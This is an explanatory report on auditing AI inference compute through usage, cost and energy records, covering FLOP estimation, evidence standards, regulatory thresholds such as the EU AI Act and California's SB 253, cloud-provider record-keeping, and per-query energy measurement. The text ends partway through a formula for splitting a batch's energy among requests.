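# Auditable measures of inference compute: energy and cost records as evidence of AI compute use

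## What an inference record is and what counts as evidence

Inference is running a trained AI model to answer requests, and inference compute is the computation this uses. Training a model takes a few very long computations, whereas inference takes many short ones, spread over users, chips and often several companies. An outside auditor who wants to know how much compute a company used for inference will look first at the records its systems already keep of each request, which show the model, the time, the price and the number of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads or writes).

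Few laws so far give anyone a reason to check how much compute inference uses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the main compute thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps) is presumed to pose systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Neither imposes a duty on inference. Yet developers can now get more out of a finished model by using more compute when it runs, through repeated sampling or longer reasoning, and Ansari notes that this sometimes takes about as much compute as a small training run. Extending the thresholds to inference would require a way to measure the compute it uses.

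### The life of a request

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens and receives an answer of 500. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, handles such a request. The program gives the request an identifier, records its arrival time, splits the text into tokens and puts the request in a queue.

In the first phase, prefill, the model processes all 1,000 tokens of the prompt together. It stores intermediate results for each token in a working memory called the KV cache, so that later steps don't have to repeat the work. Prefill ends by producing the first token of the answer. In the decode phase, the model generates the remaining tokens one at a time. Each pass through the model takes in the newest token, uses the cache and adds to it, and produces the next token. This continues until the model emits an end marker or the answer reaches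 a length limit.

Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, while decoding leaves them mostly waiting, because the chip has to fetch all of the model's weights and the cache from memory to compute a single token. According to *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026), the cache fetch grows with the length of the request. Serving programs therefore let many requests share each pass. With continuous batching, vLLM checks its queue after every step, adds new requests to those already running, and joins all their tokens into one long sequence, with masks that keep each request's text separate. A power meter on the chip measures the whole batch, so an auditor needs some rule for dividing a shared total to get the energy or chip time of one request, but not to get its token count.

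Requests also share text, and thousands of prompts may open with the same standing instructions. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes the stored results of prefill as the largest avoidable overhead in such workloads. vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens, computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each block, and looks for a match among the blocks it has kept. When it finds one, it reuses the stored results and computes only the rest, which saves work only during prefill.

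Finally, the system writes a usage record for the request. Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that all four report input and output tokens for each request. They also account separately for tokens served from a cache and for reasoning tokens, which a model generates before its answer and the user may never see. None reports the energy that a request used.

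### Who holds the records

The operator is the company whose computing is in question. It may run its models on its own chips, which also makes it the inference provider, the party that runs the model on chips it owns or rents. Or it may buy inference from others, either directly or through a gateway, a company or service that passes requests to several inference providers and bills for them. Software called a router may choose the model or provider for each request. The auditor is separate from all of these and checks what the operator has declared.

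*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong between these parties. A user authorises at most two calls to a particular model, one to draft a summary of a report and one to check it, and receives a plausible summary and a total. The program that manages the task could have added a third call. The broker, which acts as both gateway and router in the paper's scheme, could have charged for the model the user ordered and sent the work to a cheaper one. The inference provider could have inflated the token count.

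They address overcharging, where a provider is tempted to report too many tokens. An operator under a compute limit would be tempted to report too few, and a check designed to catch overreporting will not necessarily catch underreporting.

### Five units

An auditor could state the operator's inference compute in tokens, FLOP, accelerator-hours, energy or money. Token counts are the easiest to obtain, since the usage record already contains them, but they measure text rather than compute. A token takes far more compute on a large model than on a small one, and two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

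Lawmakers have written their thresholds in FLOP, which measure the amount of arithmetic performed. But none of the record fields Ansari lists is a FLOP count, so an auditor has to calculate it from other data.

An accelerator-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, whatever it computed. Cloud companies keep track of these hours because they rent chips by the hour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they turn such logs into FLOP for each customer and report the totals twice a year to the US export-control authority or to accredited auditors. The calculation is a single multiplication:

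FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic rate that the workload achieves. The other three quantities come from a data sheet or a log, but utilisation must be measured or assumed, and if it is wrong by a factor of two, so is the estimate.

Energy use, in watt-hours, depends on which equipment is metered. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* that some published figures cover only the AI chips, while others include more of the system. Money is probably the best documented of the five and the least closely tied to computation, because a price also reflects discounts, margins and contracts.

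Moving from one unit to another takes a conversion factor. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* gives a simple example. Over one day in February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers of eight chips each to run its V3 and R1 models. That is 1,814 chips, or about 43,500 accelerator-hours, which would cost roughly $87,100 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. At $3, the same computing would cost 50% more. An auditor who had only the dollar figure would need to know the assumed rent to work out the accelerator-hours.

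### Two FLOP per parameter per token

The usual bridge from tokens to FLOP is a rule of thumb. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training has set. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token, and its part is essentially one multiplication followed by one addition. That makes two operations, hence:

FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens requires 2 × 70 billion × 1,500, or about 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP.

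The rule leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. According to *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025), the compute that the rule covers is the same for every token, while the compute for attention grows in proportion to the length of the preceding text. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting electrocardiograms with language models, gives formulas for both. For a prompt of T tokens, attention adds 4 × L × d × T² FLOP, where L is the number of layers in the model and d is the width of each layer. In decoding, each new token adds 4 × L × d FLOP for every earlier position it attends to.

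A model of 70 billion parameters could plausibly have 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Attention would then add about 4 × 10^12 FLOP to the example, or 2%, which an auditor can ignore. Its share grows with prompt length, however. By the same formula, attention over a prompt of about 53,000 tokens requires as much arithmetic as everything else in prefill, and beyond that length the rule of thumb misses more than half of the arithmetic.

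Researchers also count attention differently. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), which follows the notation of Kaplan and colleagues, uses a coefficient of 2 where *LEAP-LLM* uses 4. Both are defensible because a token attends only to what precedes it, so counting all pairs of tokens in the prompt gives a figure about twice too high. But an audit rule would have to specify one coefficient, or an operator with long prompts could choose the smaller.

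Cached text, by contrast, reduces the computation. If 800 of the 1,000 input tokens come from the cache, the model processes only 700 tokens in all, and the computation falls to 9.8 × 10^13 FLOP, less than half the amount without caching. An auditor whose records show 1,000 input tokens and no cache field would overstate the computation by a factor of more than two. Speculative decoding, which Gordic also describes, can lead an auditor to understate it. A small model proposes several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in one pass. Both models perform arithmetic for the rejected tokens, but a count of the tokens in the answer leaves them out.

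Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so the rule holds with the active parameters alone. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) lists 671 billion parameters for DeepSeek V3, of which 37 billion are active in a single pass. The example request would take about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP on that model, and an auditor who used the total parameter count by mistake would get 18 times as much. Chip time does not shrink in the same proportion, because different requests in a batch use different parts of the model. Aleph Alpha notes that a large batch may force the system to load nearly all 671 billion parameters from memory.

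Converting FLOP to chip time makes the result depend on utilisation again. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule to a 70-billion-parameter dense model on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with a peak of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second and a rent of $2 an hour. On their figures, the example takes about 0.11 seconds on one chip and costs about 0.006 cents if the chip runs at its theoretical peak. They chose that speed as a conservative assumption for a different estimate. At 10% utilisation, both the time and the cost are ten times larger.

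Utilisation also varies between requests. A prompt of 1,400 tokens with an answer of 100, and a prompt of 100 with an answer of 1,400, both come to 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP under the rule. The second will normally occupy the hardware for much longer, since most of its tokens come from the slow decode phase. Oviedo and colleagues observe that decoding often dominates energy use in real workloads, although prefill accounts for two thirds of the arithmetic in the example. So no single rate converts FLOP to accelerator-hours, and an auditor needs at least the split between input and output tokens to choose a sensible one.

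### Three standards of evidence

Suppose an operator submits a million usage records, each identical to the example, and declares 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP of inference. An auditor can test that declaration against three standards, each harder to meet than the last.

The lowest level is that the records exist, meaning that the operator made them at the time, kept them and has not changed them since. Cryptographic commitments can help establish this. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) describes them as published fingerprints that tie a provider to a particular sequence of tokens or accounting entries, so that it cannot quietly substitute another later. A commitment does not prove that the recorded number is true or, as the same paper notes, that the model ran faithfully.

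A record is correct if the named model processed the stated number of tokens for that request. *Token Inflation* (2026) explains that this is hard for outsiders to establish because the provider controls the model, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the execution. The auditor has to rely on indirect signs that the provider can often influence.

Completeness is a property of the whole set of records, and it means that none are missing. Even if a million records are all correct, the operator may have served a second million requests and withheld those records. Du and colleagues describe a case in which every receipt is valid but the set is incomplete. An inference provider meters two calls correctly, but the broker submits the receipt for one of them twice and omits the other. A verifier who checks each receipt separately finds both valid, and the total matches the listed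 charges. Du and colleagues' protocol detects the fraud by matching every call that a provider accepted with exactly one receipt. It can do so even when the broker's invoice is consistent, because the provider may submit its own signed record of the handoff. But they claim this only with respect to the authenticated evidence that reaches the auditor. If an operator runs a model on its own chips for its own purposes, there may be no other party with a record to submit.

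Baker and colleagues apply to AI computing the two tests that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to a state's nuclear declarations, whether they are correct and whether they are complete. They count a declaration as correct if the declared training or inference took place as claimed. It is complete if the declared data centres have no undeclared large-scale uses and there are no undeclared large clusters elsewhere. They restrict both tests to computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, partly because smaller uses would require more precise and more intrusive methods. To test completeness, they use compute accounting, which checks whether the declared workloads add up to what the known hardware could have done. A usage record, by contrast, starts with a single request, which leaves open which of the three standards a collection of such records can reach.

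## Deciding what the records must show

What an auditor needs from usage records depends on whether they must show that the operator exceeded a limit or stayed within it. Suppose a rule caps inference at 3 × 10^20 FLOP a month, and the operator submits its million identical records, which total 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP. Even if every record is correct, the operator may have broken the cap, because a second million that it withheld would bring the total to 4.2 × 10^20. Now suppose an insider gives the auditor 1.5 million correct records, which total 3.15 × 10^20. These prove that the operator exceeded the cap, whatever else it ran. An incomplete set of correct records can therefore prove a breach, but proving compliance with a cap takes a complete set. Most rules on inference would set a cap, so operators would need complete records to show that they complied.

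### Five claims a rule might require

| Claim | Unit that fits | Whose use counts | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total inference stays below a cap | FLOP, with accelerator-hours as a check | The operator's, on its own chips, rented chips and through bought tokens | Complete records |
| A customer stays below a provisioning limit | Accelerator-hours for rented chips, tokens for access to a model | One customer's, across all its accounts and affiliates | A complete customer ledger, from every provider if the limit spans several |
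| Someone reports unusually large inference spending | FLOP, with money or tokens as a warning sign | Whoever ordered the task | Correct records to show that a report is due, complete ones to show that nobody missed one |
| Chips do inference and not training | Accelerator-hours | Everyone's who uses the listed chips | An account of every hour on every listed chip |
| Inference for AI research stays below a limit | Accelerator-hours, sorted by purpose | The developer's own | Complete records and evidence of purpose |

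Lawmakers who capped total inference would probably choose FLOP, to match the training thresholds. Accelerator-hours are easier to check, but a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, so a rule based on them would need a standard hour. Markets have begun to define one. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan by the exchange company CME and the data company Silicon Data for futures contracts whose unit is one H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for an hour, with preset coefficients for other chips. The Chinese company DataCanvas already bills in units of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for one hour, or about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP. Li and colleagues count at least five public meanings of "standard compute unit", so a rule that used the term without defining it would let the AI operator choose among them.

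A cap also has to cover tokens that the operator buys, or the operator could avoid it by moving work to an outside provider. The provider must then not count that work under its own cap, or the regulator will count it twice.

Under a provisioning limit, a provider may not supply any one customer with more than a set amount of compute. The provider holds the records and has a commercial reason to log every billable hour. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge that customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter this billing data. But customers can get around the limit by splitting their orders among providers. Heim and colleagues compare this with "structuring", in which criminals break one bank transaction into several to stay under a reporting threshold, and they recommend standard reports that a regulator can combine across providers. Inference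 is easier to split than training, because a million separate requests can go to ten unconnected providers.

The customer could also stop renting chips and buy tokens from a company that runs the model for it. Heim and colleagues' scheme excludes services that sell access to ready-made models. A limit on rented chips alone would not cover these services, so it also needs an equivalent in tokens.

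The case for a reporting trigger rests on developers' ability to substitute inference compute for training compute. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it can sample many answers or reason for longer. In such a case, a developer could stay far below a training threshold and make up the difference at inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, proposes that regulators monitor inference compute along with data and algorithmic innovation, because he saw signs that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. Heim and colleagues suggest that thresholds for deployed systems could also depend on the scale of deployment, access to the outside world, and the ability to act with little supervision.

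Suppose the trigger were 10^24 FLOP of inference on one task. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 7 trillion tokens. H100s running at their theoretical peak would take about 140,000 accelerator-hours, which would cost $280,000 at $2 an hour. At 10% utilisation, the same computation would cost $2.8 million. An inefficient operator would therefore reach a trigger set in dollars after far less computation than an efficient one. The regulator would also have to define a task, since one project may send millions of requests from several accounts, and token counts alone do not show which requests belong together.

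The trigger would also become outdated. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by roughly a factor of three a year on the most demanding benchmarks, and expects a similar decline for inference. If the inference compute needed fell at that pace, a trigger of 10^24 would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 after three years to catch the same capability.

To check a claim that certain chips do inference and not training, an auditor starts with a list of the chips and asks how their time was used. A thousand chips have 720,000 accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. If usage records account for 600,000 of those hours, the chips may have been idle or training during the other 120,000. The records need to be complete only for these chips, not for the whole company.

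Technical data could help to distinguish very large training runs from other workloads. Heim and colleagues expect such a run to show tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among them and little traffic to the outside. They cite classifiers that sorted AI workloads by model architecture with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly got such results by running the workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a customer to the regulator. They also expect some customers to disguise their workloads.

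The line between training and inference is also blurred. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model generates large numbers of answers and a program then adjusts the model according to how good they were. Generating those answers is technically inference, so whoever writes a rule would have to decide whether to count it as training or inference.

A limit on inference for AI research is the hardest of the five to audit. Requests to fix a bug in training code and in a hospital's billing system may leave identical usage records. Ansari discusses logging which parts of a mixture-of-experts model each request activates, which might separate code from other text but would not separate AI research from other programming. Project labels could do that, but the operator assigns them. Most of this use is also internal, so there may be no customer or invoice. Ansari cites legal work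 in which Matteo Pistillo finds that the EU AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but nobody has yet worked out what that means for inference records.

### What present laws collect

The main compute thresholds count training, so none of these five claims is a legal duty under them. However, Caputo explains that Article 51 of the AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever compute went into it. He still expects the figure of 10^25 FLOP to matter most in practice, because it gives officials a definite cut-off, and he thinks the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be read quite broadly to include reasoning at the time of use.

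The revoked US executive order had a second reporting trigger, based on hardware. According to Heim and colleagues, owners of a computing cluster had to report its existence and location if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 50,000 H100s have a combined peak performance of 10^20 operations per second. This trigger would have covered a cluster used only for inference, but it depended on the cluster's capacity rather than how much anyone used it.

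Annex XI of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires developers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, the compute used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that does not know the energy figure may base it on the computational resources used. An auditor could perhaps use this documentation to check a conversion factor, but it does not include the number or length of the requests the model answered.

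EU reporting on data centres works at the level of the building. Heim and colleagues list what sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment had to report as of 2024. The list includes installed power, energy consumption, data traffic in and out, data stored and processed, temperature settings, use of waste heat, and renewable energy. To see why this does not give the compute of a request, write the site's total as a sum:

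site energy = requests × average energy per request + training + other computing + cooling and losses

The operator reports the left side. The auditor doesn't know any of the values on the right, including the number of requests. At full load, 500 kilowatts of equipment uses about 4.4 gigawatt-hours in a year, whether it answers questions, trains a model or streams films. In Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?*, Eric Masanet, who studies data-centre energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says that researchers cannot always tell what the machines in a data centre are doing, and that technology companies' published reports generally have no separate line for AI.

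California collects emissions data, which are one step further removed from computation than energy data. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the state law SB 253 applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report Scope 1 emissions, which come from sources they own or control, and Scope 2 emissions, which come from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling they buy. The first reports were due on 10 November 2026. Marketplace reports that the law covers about 2,500 companies and that OpenAI and Anthropic had not published such figures before.

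To estimate compute from these reports, an auditor would first have to convert carbon emissions back into energy. Using one gigawatt-hour causes 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but only 50 tonnes on a grid that emits 50 grams. The company could therefore halve its reported emissions by switching to a cleaner grid, while still serving the same number of requests. The auditor would then have to calculate compute from energy as before, but for a whole company.

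Rented chips cause a further problem. An AI company that runs models in its own data centre buys the electricity and reports the emissions under Scope 2. If it rents chips, the cloud company usually buys the electricity, so the emissions normally fall under the AI company's Scope 3, which covers indirect emissions from suppliers and customers. Scope 3 reporting was due to start in 2027.

On 9 November 2026, the day before the first deadline, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead but found the Scope 3 requirement likely unconstitutional (National Law Review, *Split Decision*, 2026). The judges treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they convey facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. Scope 3 reports concern the conduct of independent third parties, and the court found their connection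 to investment decisions too remote. The ruling concerns a preliminary injunction and is not a final judgment, so either side could still ask for a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court.

The court's distinction could matter for a US rule on inference. A duty to report inference on a company's own chips looks more like Scope 1 and 2, and a duty to report what its suppliers ran looks more like Scope 3. The analogy is limited because the court tied its reasoning to investors, whereas a safety rule would rest on a different public interest. Still, it suggests that each company should report the computing on chips it controls and leave the regulator to combine the reports.

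China's national statistics measure computing capacity. According to Li and colleagues, companies report the theoretical peak of their chips in FP32 (32-bit arithmetic) every quarter, and officials can fall back on random checks of electricity and traffic meters. Language models usually run in lower precision, where the same chip is much faster, and the ratio between the two speeds varies by type of chip. More importantly for an audit, a data centre has the same theoretical peak whether it is busy or idle. An auditor can therefore use the figure as an upper limit on inference, but not to determine how much took place.

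Li and colleagues at KunlunMeta Research in Shanghai instead propose a dynamic meter that starts from a chip's rated performance and corrects for the connections between chips, overheating, faults and competing workloads. They argue that nobody can work out these losses from a data sheet, because two identical machines have the same data sheet even when heat has slowed one of them down. That argument is sound, and it also applies to an auditor who multiplies the number of chips by an assumed utilisation.

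Li and colleagues' test is less convincing. It covers ten servers with eight chips each. For some chips, the rating they calibrated from experience differs from the one they projected from data sheets, by 10.5% for Nvidia's H200, 74.2% for AMD's MI300X and about 31% in the opposite direction for two Chinese chips. They take this as evidence that data sheets are not enough. But they also say outsiders cannot reproduce the calibrated values from the data sheets, so the gap could partly come from the calibration.

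The next test compares the bill with what the servers could deliver. Over 720 hours at 78%, they could deliver about 33,400 unit-hours, and the site billed 33,000. This test catches a seller that charges for more computing than its machines can do. But an operator under a cap has an incentive to underreport, and it could report half its real use and still pass easily.

The energy figure also depends heavily on the choice of meter. Li and colleagues give 0.26 unit-hours per kilowatt-hour, which matches the site's design capacity of 180 kilowatts running all month. The servers actually drew about 54.5 kilowatts, which puts the same work at about 0.84 unit-hours per kilowatt-hour, more than three times as much.

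### How ready the monitoring is

If existing reports do not include the compute each request used, a regulator would have to ask for new reports. Ansari's study is the most systematic attempt so far to determine which ones providers could supply. It rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a major provider already has its technical basis in production, "near-term" if the basis exists but needs two or three years of integration, "requires R&D" if important parts are missing, and "speculative" if it exists only as an academic idea. The ratings are based on the same documentation from four large vendors as Ansari's comparison of usage records.

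Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person then scored seven of the twenty items and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven items are too few to make either figure very reliable.

A separate set of ratings asks who might try to defeat each mechanism. Ansari distinguishes developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model, each at three levels of capability. The deployer serves the model to others, so for most audits it is the operator. The six monitoring mechanisms fare as follows against it:

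| What the provider records | Readiness | Low-capability deployer | Medium-capability deployer | State-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | Deployable | Inadequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Cached and reasoning tokens | Deployable | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |
| Region that served the request | Deployable | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Account identity | Deployable | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
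| Active parts of the model | Near-term | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Energy and cost per request | Speculative | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

By contrast, Ansari rates token accounting as adequate against users at all three levels. Providers built it to charge their customers, and it works for that, but it works much less well when the provider is under suspicion. Token accounting is rated worse against the weakest deployer than against a stronger one, which is odd because an operator with more resources can hardly be easier to audit. That is a reason to trust the overall pattern more than any single rating.

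Ansari finds that none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state-level deployer. Only three are partly useful, rate limits and two methods that rely on cryptography. Such a deployer can run models on its own hardware, outside the platforms whose records the mechanisms depend on.

Ansari's rating of energy monitoring as speculative is harder to defend on his own terms. He writes that data centres already have power meters, that chips already report their power draw, and that only a product decision keeps this information out of the response to a request. That is close to his definition of near-term, and he rates two other mechanisms near-term for the same reason. The first is data on which parts of a model a request activated, which exist internally but which no vendor shows its customers. The second is secure hardware that vendors own but have not connected to their model services.

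Energy figures for single requests call for some caution, because someone has to divide a batch's energy among its requests. But a provider could publish a rule for doing so and return an estimate with each answer. Such estimates seem possible in the near term, while figures that an outsider could verify are further off. Ansari found that none of the four vendors he examined returns energy per request, but a smaller company might. Even so, Marketplace reported in November 2026 that the public had no way to know the emissions of a single AI query.

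Ansari also predicts that EU energy reporting will soon force vendors to provide per-request figures. He cites the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which governs what companies publish about themselves, but the duty to report on data centres comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive. A company can comply with either by reporting totals, and a data-centre operator can read most of its figures off the building's meters. In his mapping of mechanisms to policies, Ansari marks energy monitoring as irrelevant to domestic regulation. Scope 3 reporting might have created some pressure by giving customers a reason to ask their AI suppliers for the energy behind each purchase, but in California the Ninth Circuit has probably removed that reason for now.

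### Cloud providers as record keepers

A regulator could avoid most of these difficulties by asking the companies that rent out the chips. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should keep records for AI regulation much as banks do for financial regulation, and that they already have most of what they need to do so. Providers keep billing logs and monitor power and network traffic to keep their clusters running, and some also collect data on how busy each chip is. They do not normally inspect customers' code or data.

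Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate compute from these records. The theoretical estimate converts accelerator-hours into FLOP using an assumed utilisation. The empirical estimate uses measurements, such as on-chip counts of instructions executed or the flow of data to and from the chip's memory. Power draw can help where neither estimate is available, although it does not rise in direct proportion to the work done.

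The cruder estimate may be enough to check compliance with a cap. A customer that rents 100 H100s for a 30-day month can perform at most about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, even at the theoretical peak. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the customer has no other source of compute, the auditor can confirm compliance without usage records. The condition about other sources is the weak point, because the auditor must still check that the customer has declared all its compute. But this means looking for undeclared chips or contracts, which are fewer and larger than undeclared requests.

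The method is much weaker when the cloud provider and the AI company are the same firm or close partners. Heim and colleagues want the duties to apply in these cases too, so that a company cannot escape them by calling its use internal. The records would still exist, but the auditor would no longer have two parties with separate interests in them.

The main objection to monitoring inference is that it intrudes on users. Ansari points out that monitoring a training run concerns a developer's project, while monitoring inference can extend to a person's individual questions. In his view, a system that checks the compute and content of each query is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and it is unresolved whether existing privacy law would allow it. The laws of several countries may also apply, since a user in one country may send a request to a provider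 based in a second, which answers it from a data centre in a third.

Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a small number of companies with very large workloads, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals more strictly than firms. Each side is right about the records it has in mind. An auditor can learn almost nothing about a corporate customer's users from its monthly total of accelerator-hours, and that total is enough to check a provisioning limit and often a cap. To check a limit on AI research, however, the auditor may have to look at what people asked.

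The usage record without the text falls between these. It reveals less than the conversation but still shows which account used a model, when, and how many tokens it used. Providers may not keep the text for long anyway. Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers some customers the option of having no data retained. An annual audit would find little of the text left, and nobody can recount the tokens without it.

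## Measuring the energy of a query

An auditor who can't recount the tokens may still be able to use energy measurements, because a meter records energy without anyone reading what users wrote. But the energy attributed to a single query depends on which equipment the measurement includes and how the provider divides a batch's energy among its queries, and those choices can change the result by far more than sensor error.

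### The chip sensor

Most published measurements start with the power sensor on the circuit board of a GPU, the most common type of AI chip. On newer Nvidia boards, the incoming current passes through a small resistor, and the voltage across the resistor is used to calculate the current and then the power. Operators read the result through Nvidia's management library, NVML, or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that uses NVML.

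In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) compared the power sensors in more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with an external meter. Nvidia's documentation gives the sensors' accuracy as ±5 watts, but the researchers found it was ±5%, which is 35 watts on a chip that draws 700. If 10,000 such chips all erred by that much in the same direction, the total would be off by 350 kilowatts. Independent errors would largely cancel out, so an auditor of a large fleet needs to know whether the sensors share a bias.

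Yang and colleagues also found that on the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, the sensor samples power during only 25% of the runtime, so the power drawn during the rest goes unrecorded. For one program that ran for about a third of a second on an A100, nvidia-smi reported anything from 80 to 200 watts. Better measurement practices reduced the error in measured energy by 35% on average and by up to 65%. Sampling gaps probably matter less over a month of mixed traffic than over a single request, because high and low readings can average out.

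Data-centre GPUs also have a counter that records the total energy they have used, which an auditor can read before and after a period of work. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter as its main measure, because power readings averaged over one second are too coarse to measure a short decode phase. Even Nvidia's newer "instantaneous" readings refresh only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025).

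Researchers disagree about how far to trust the counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of training, calls it exact for the purpose. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) warns that naive use is unreliable on the A100 and H100 because of the 25% sampling. Yang and colleagues drew their conclusion from power readings, so it applies to the counter only if the counter adds up the same samples. Checking the counter against an external meter could settle this for a given chip.

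External meters are far more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used one with a stated accuracy of 0.07% plus 0.04% of the measuring range, connected to the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. But *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that such meters need dedicated installation and do not scale easily to large clusters. That study relied on chip sensors and checked them against wall power for two of its devices. An auditor could similarly meter a random sample of servers and use the results to correct the sensor readings from the others.

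### From the server to the building

A chip sensor leaves out the rest of the server. For *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), researchers read three sets of sensors together on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. One covered the GPUs, another the main processor (CPU) and memory (DRAM), and the third the whole machine. Subtraction gives the power that no component sensor explains:

P_others = P_system − P_GPU − P_CPU − P_DRAM

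This remainder includes the fans, the storage drives, the circuit board and the losses in converting voltage. Two of the three sets of sensors report CPU power, so an auditor can compare their readings to find a faulty or altered one.

Two accurate sensors can give different readings for the same chip if they sit at different points in the circuit. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes server-level counters on two supercomputers, Frontier and Portage. Tests during product development found the counters accurate to within 5% on Frontier and 1% on Portage. They read consistently higher than the chips' own sensors because they sit upstream of the last voltage regulators and include the losses there. On Frontier, only the server total includes the network cards.

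The most complete published account of the remaining steps comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, began by listing every model behind the Gemini app, including the small ones that classify, rank and route prompts. They then identified the machines assigned to those models and measured their power at the power supply units. Finally, they allowed for the building with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total energy of a data centre divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment:

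total energy = sum over machines and hours of (average power × time allocated × PUE)

The allocated time includes periods when a machine sits idle in case of a surge in traffic or a failure elsewhere. For the median Gemini text prompt in May 2025, the total was 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, the CPU and memory for 0.06, idle machines for 0.02, and cooling and other overhead for 0.02. The figure excludes training, users' own devices and the network outside the servers.

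Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh for comparison with laboratory benchmarks. It covers only the active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Google could therefore have reported either figure for the same product in the same month, although the broader one is 2.4 times as large.

An environmental report should include the electricity used by idle machines and cooling in its figure. But these perform no inference, so an auditor estimating computation must either subtract their electricity or use a conversion factor that allows for it. If the factor assumes the full 0.24 Wh and the operator reports only the 0.14 Wh used by its chips, the auditor will underestimate the computation by 42%.

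### Dividing a batch

Suppose two requests run together and use 1,000 joules (about 0.28 watt-hours). Request A has 100 input tokens and 900 output tokens, and request B has 900 input tokens and 100 output tokens. If the provider splits the energy in proportion to total tokens, each request gets 500 joules. If it counts only output tokens, A gets 900 joules and B gets 100. The meter reading is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which split is right.

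*Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (2026) starts from the condition that the shares must add up to the metered total, so that no energy disappears and nobody invents any. Both splits meet it, as would countless others. To choose among them, the paper uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint cost. It charges each request the extra energy that the request adds, averaged over every order in which the requests could have joined the batch. For request i in a group N of n requests:

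share of i = Σ over groups S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [E(S with i) − E(S)]

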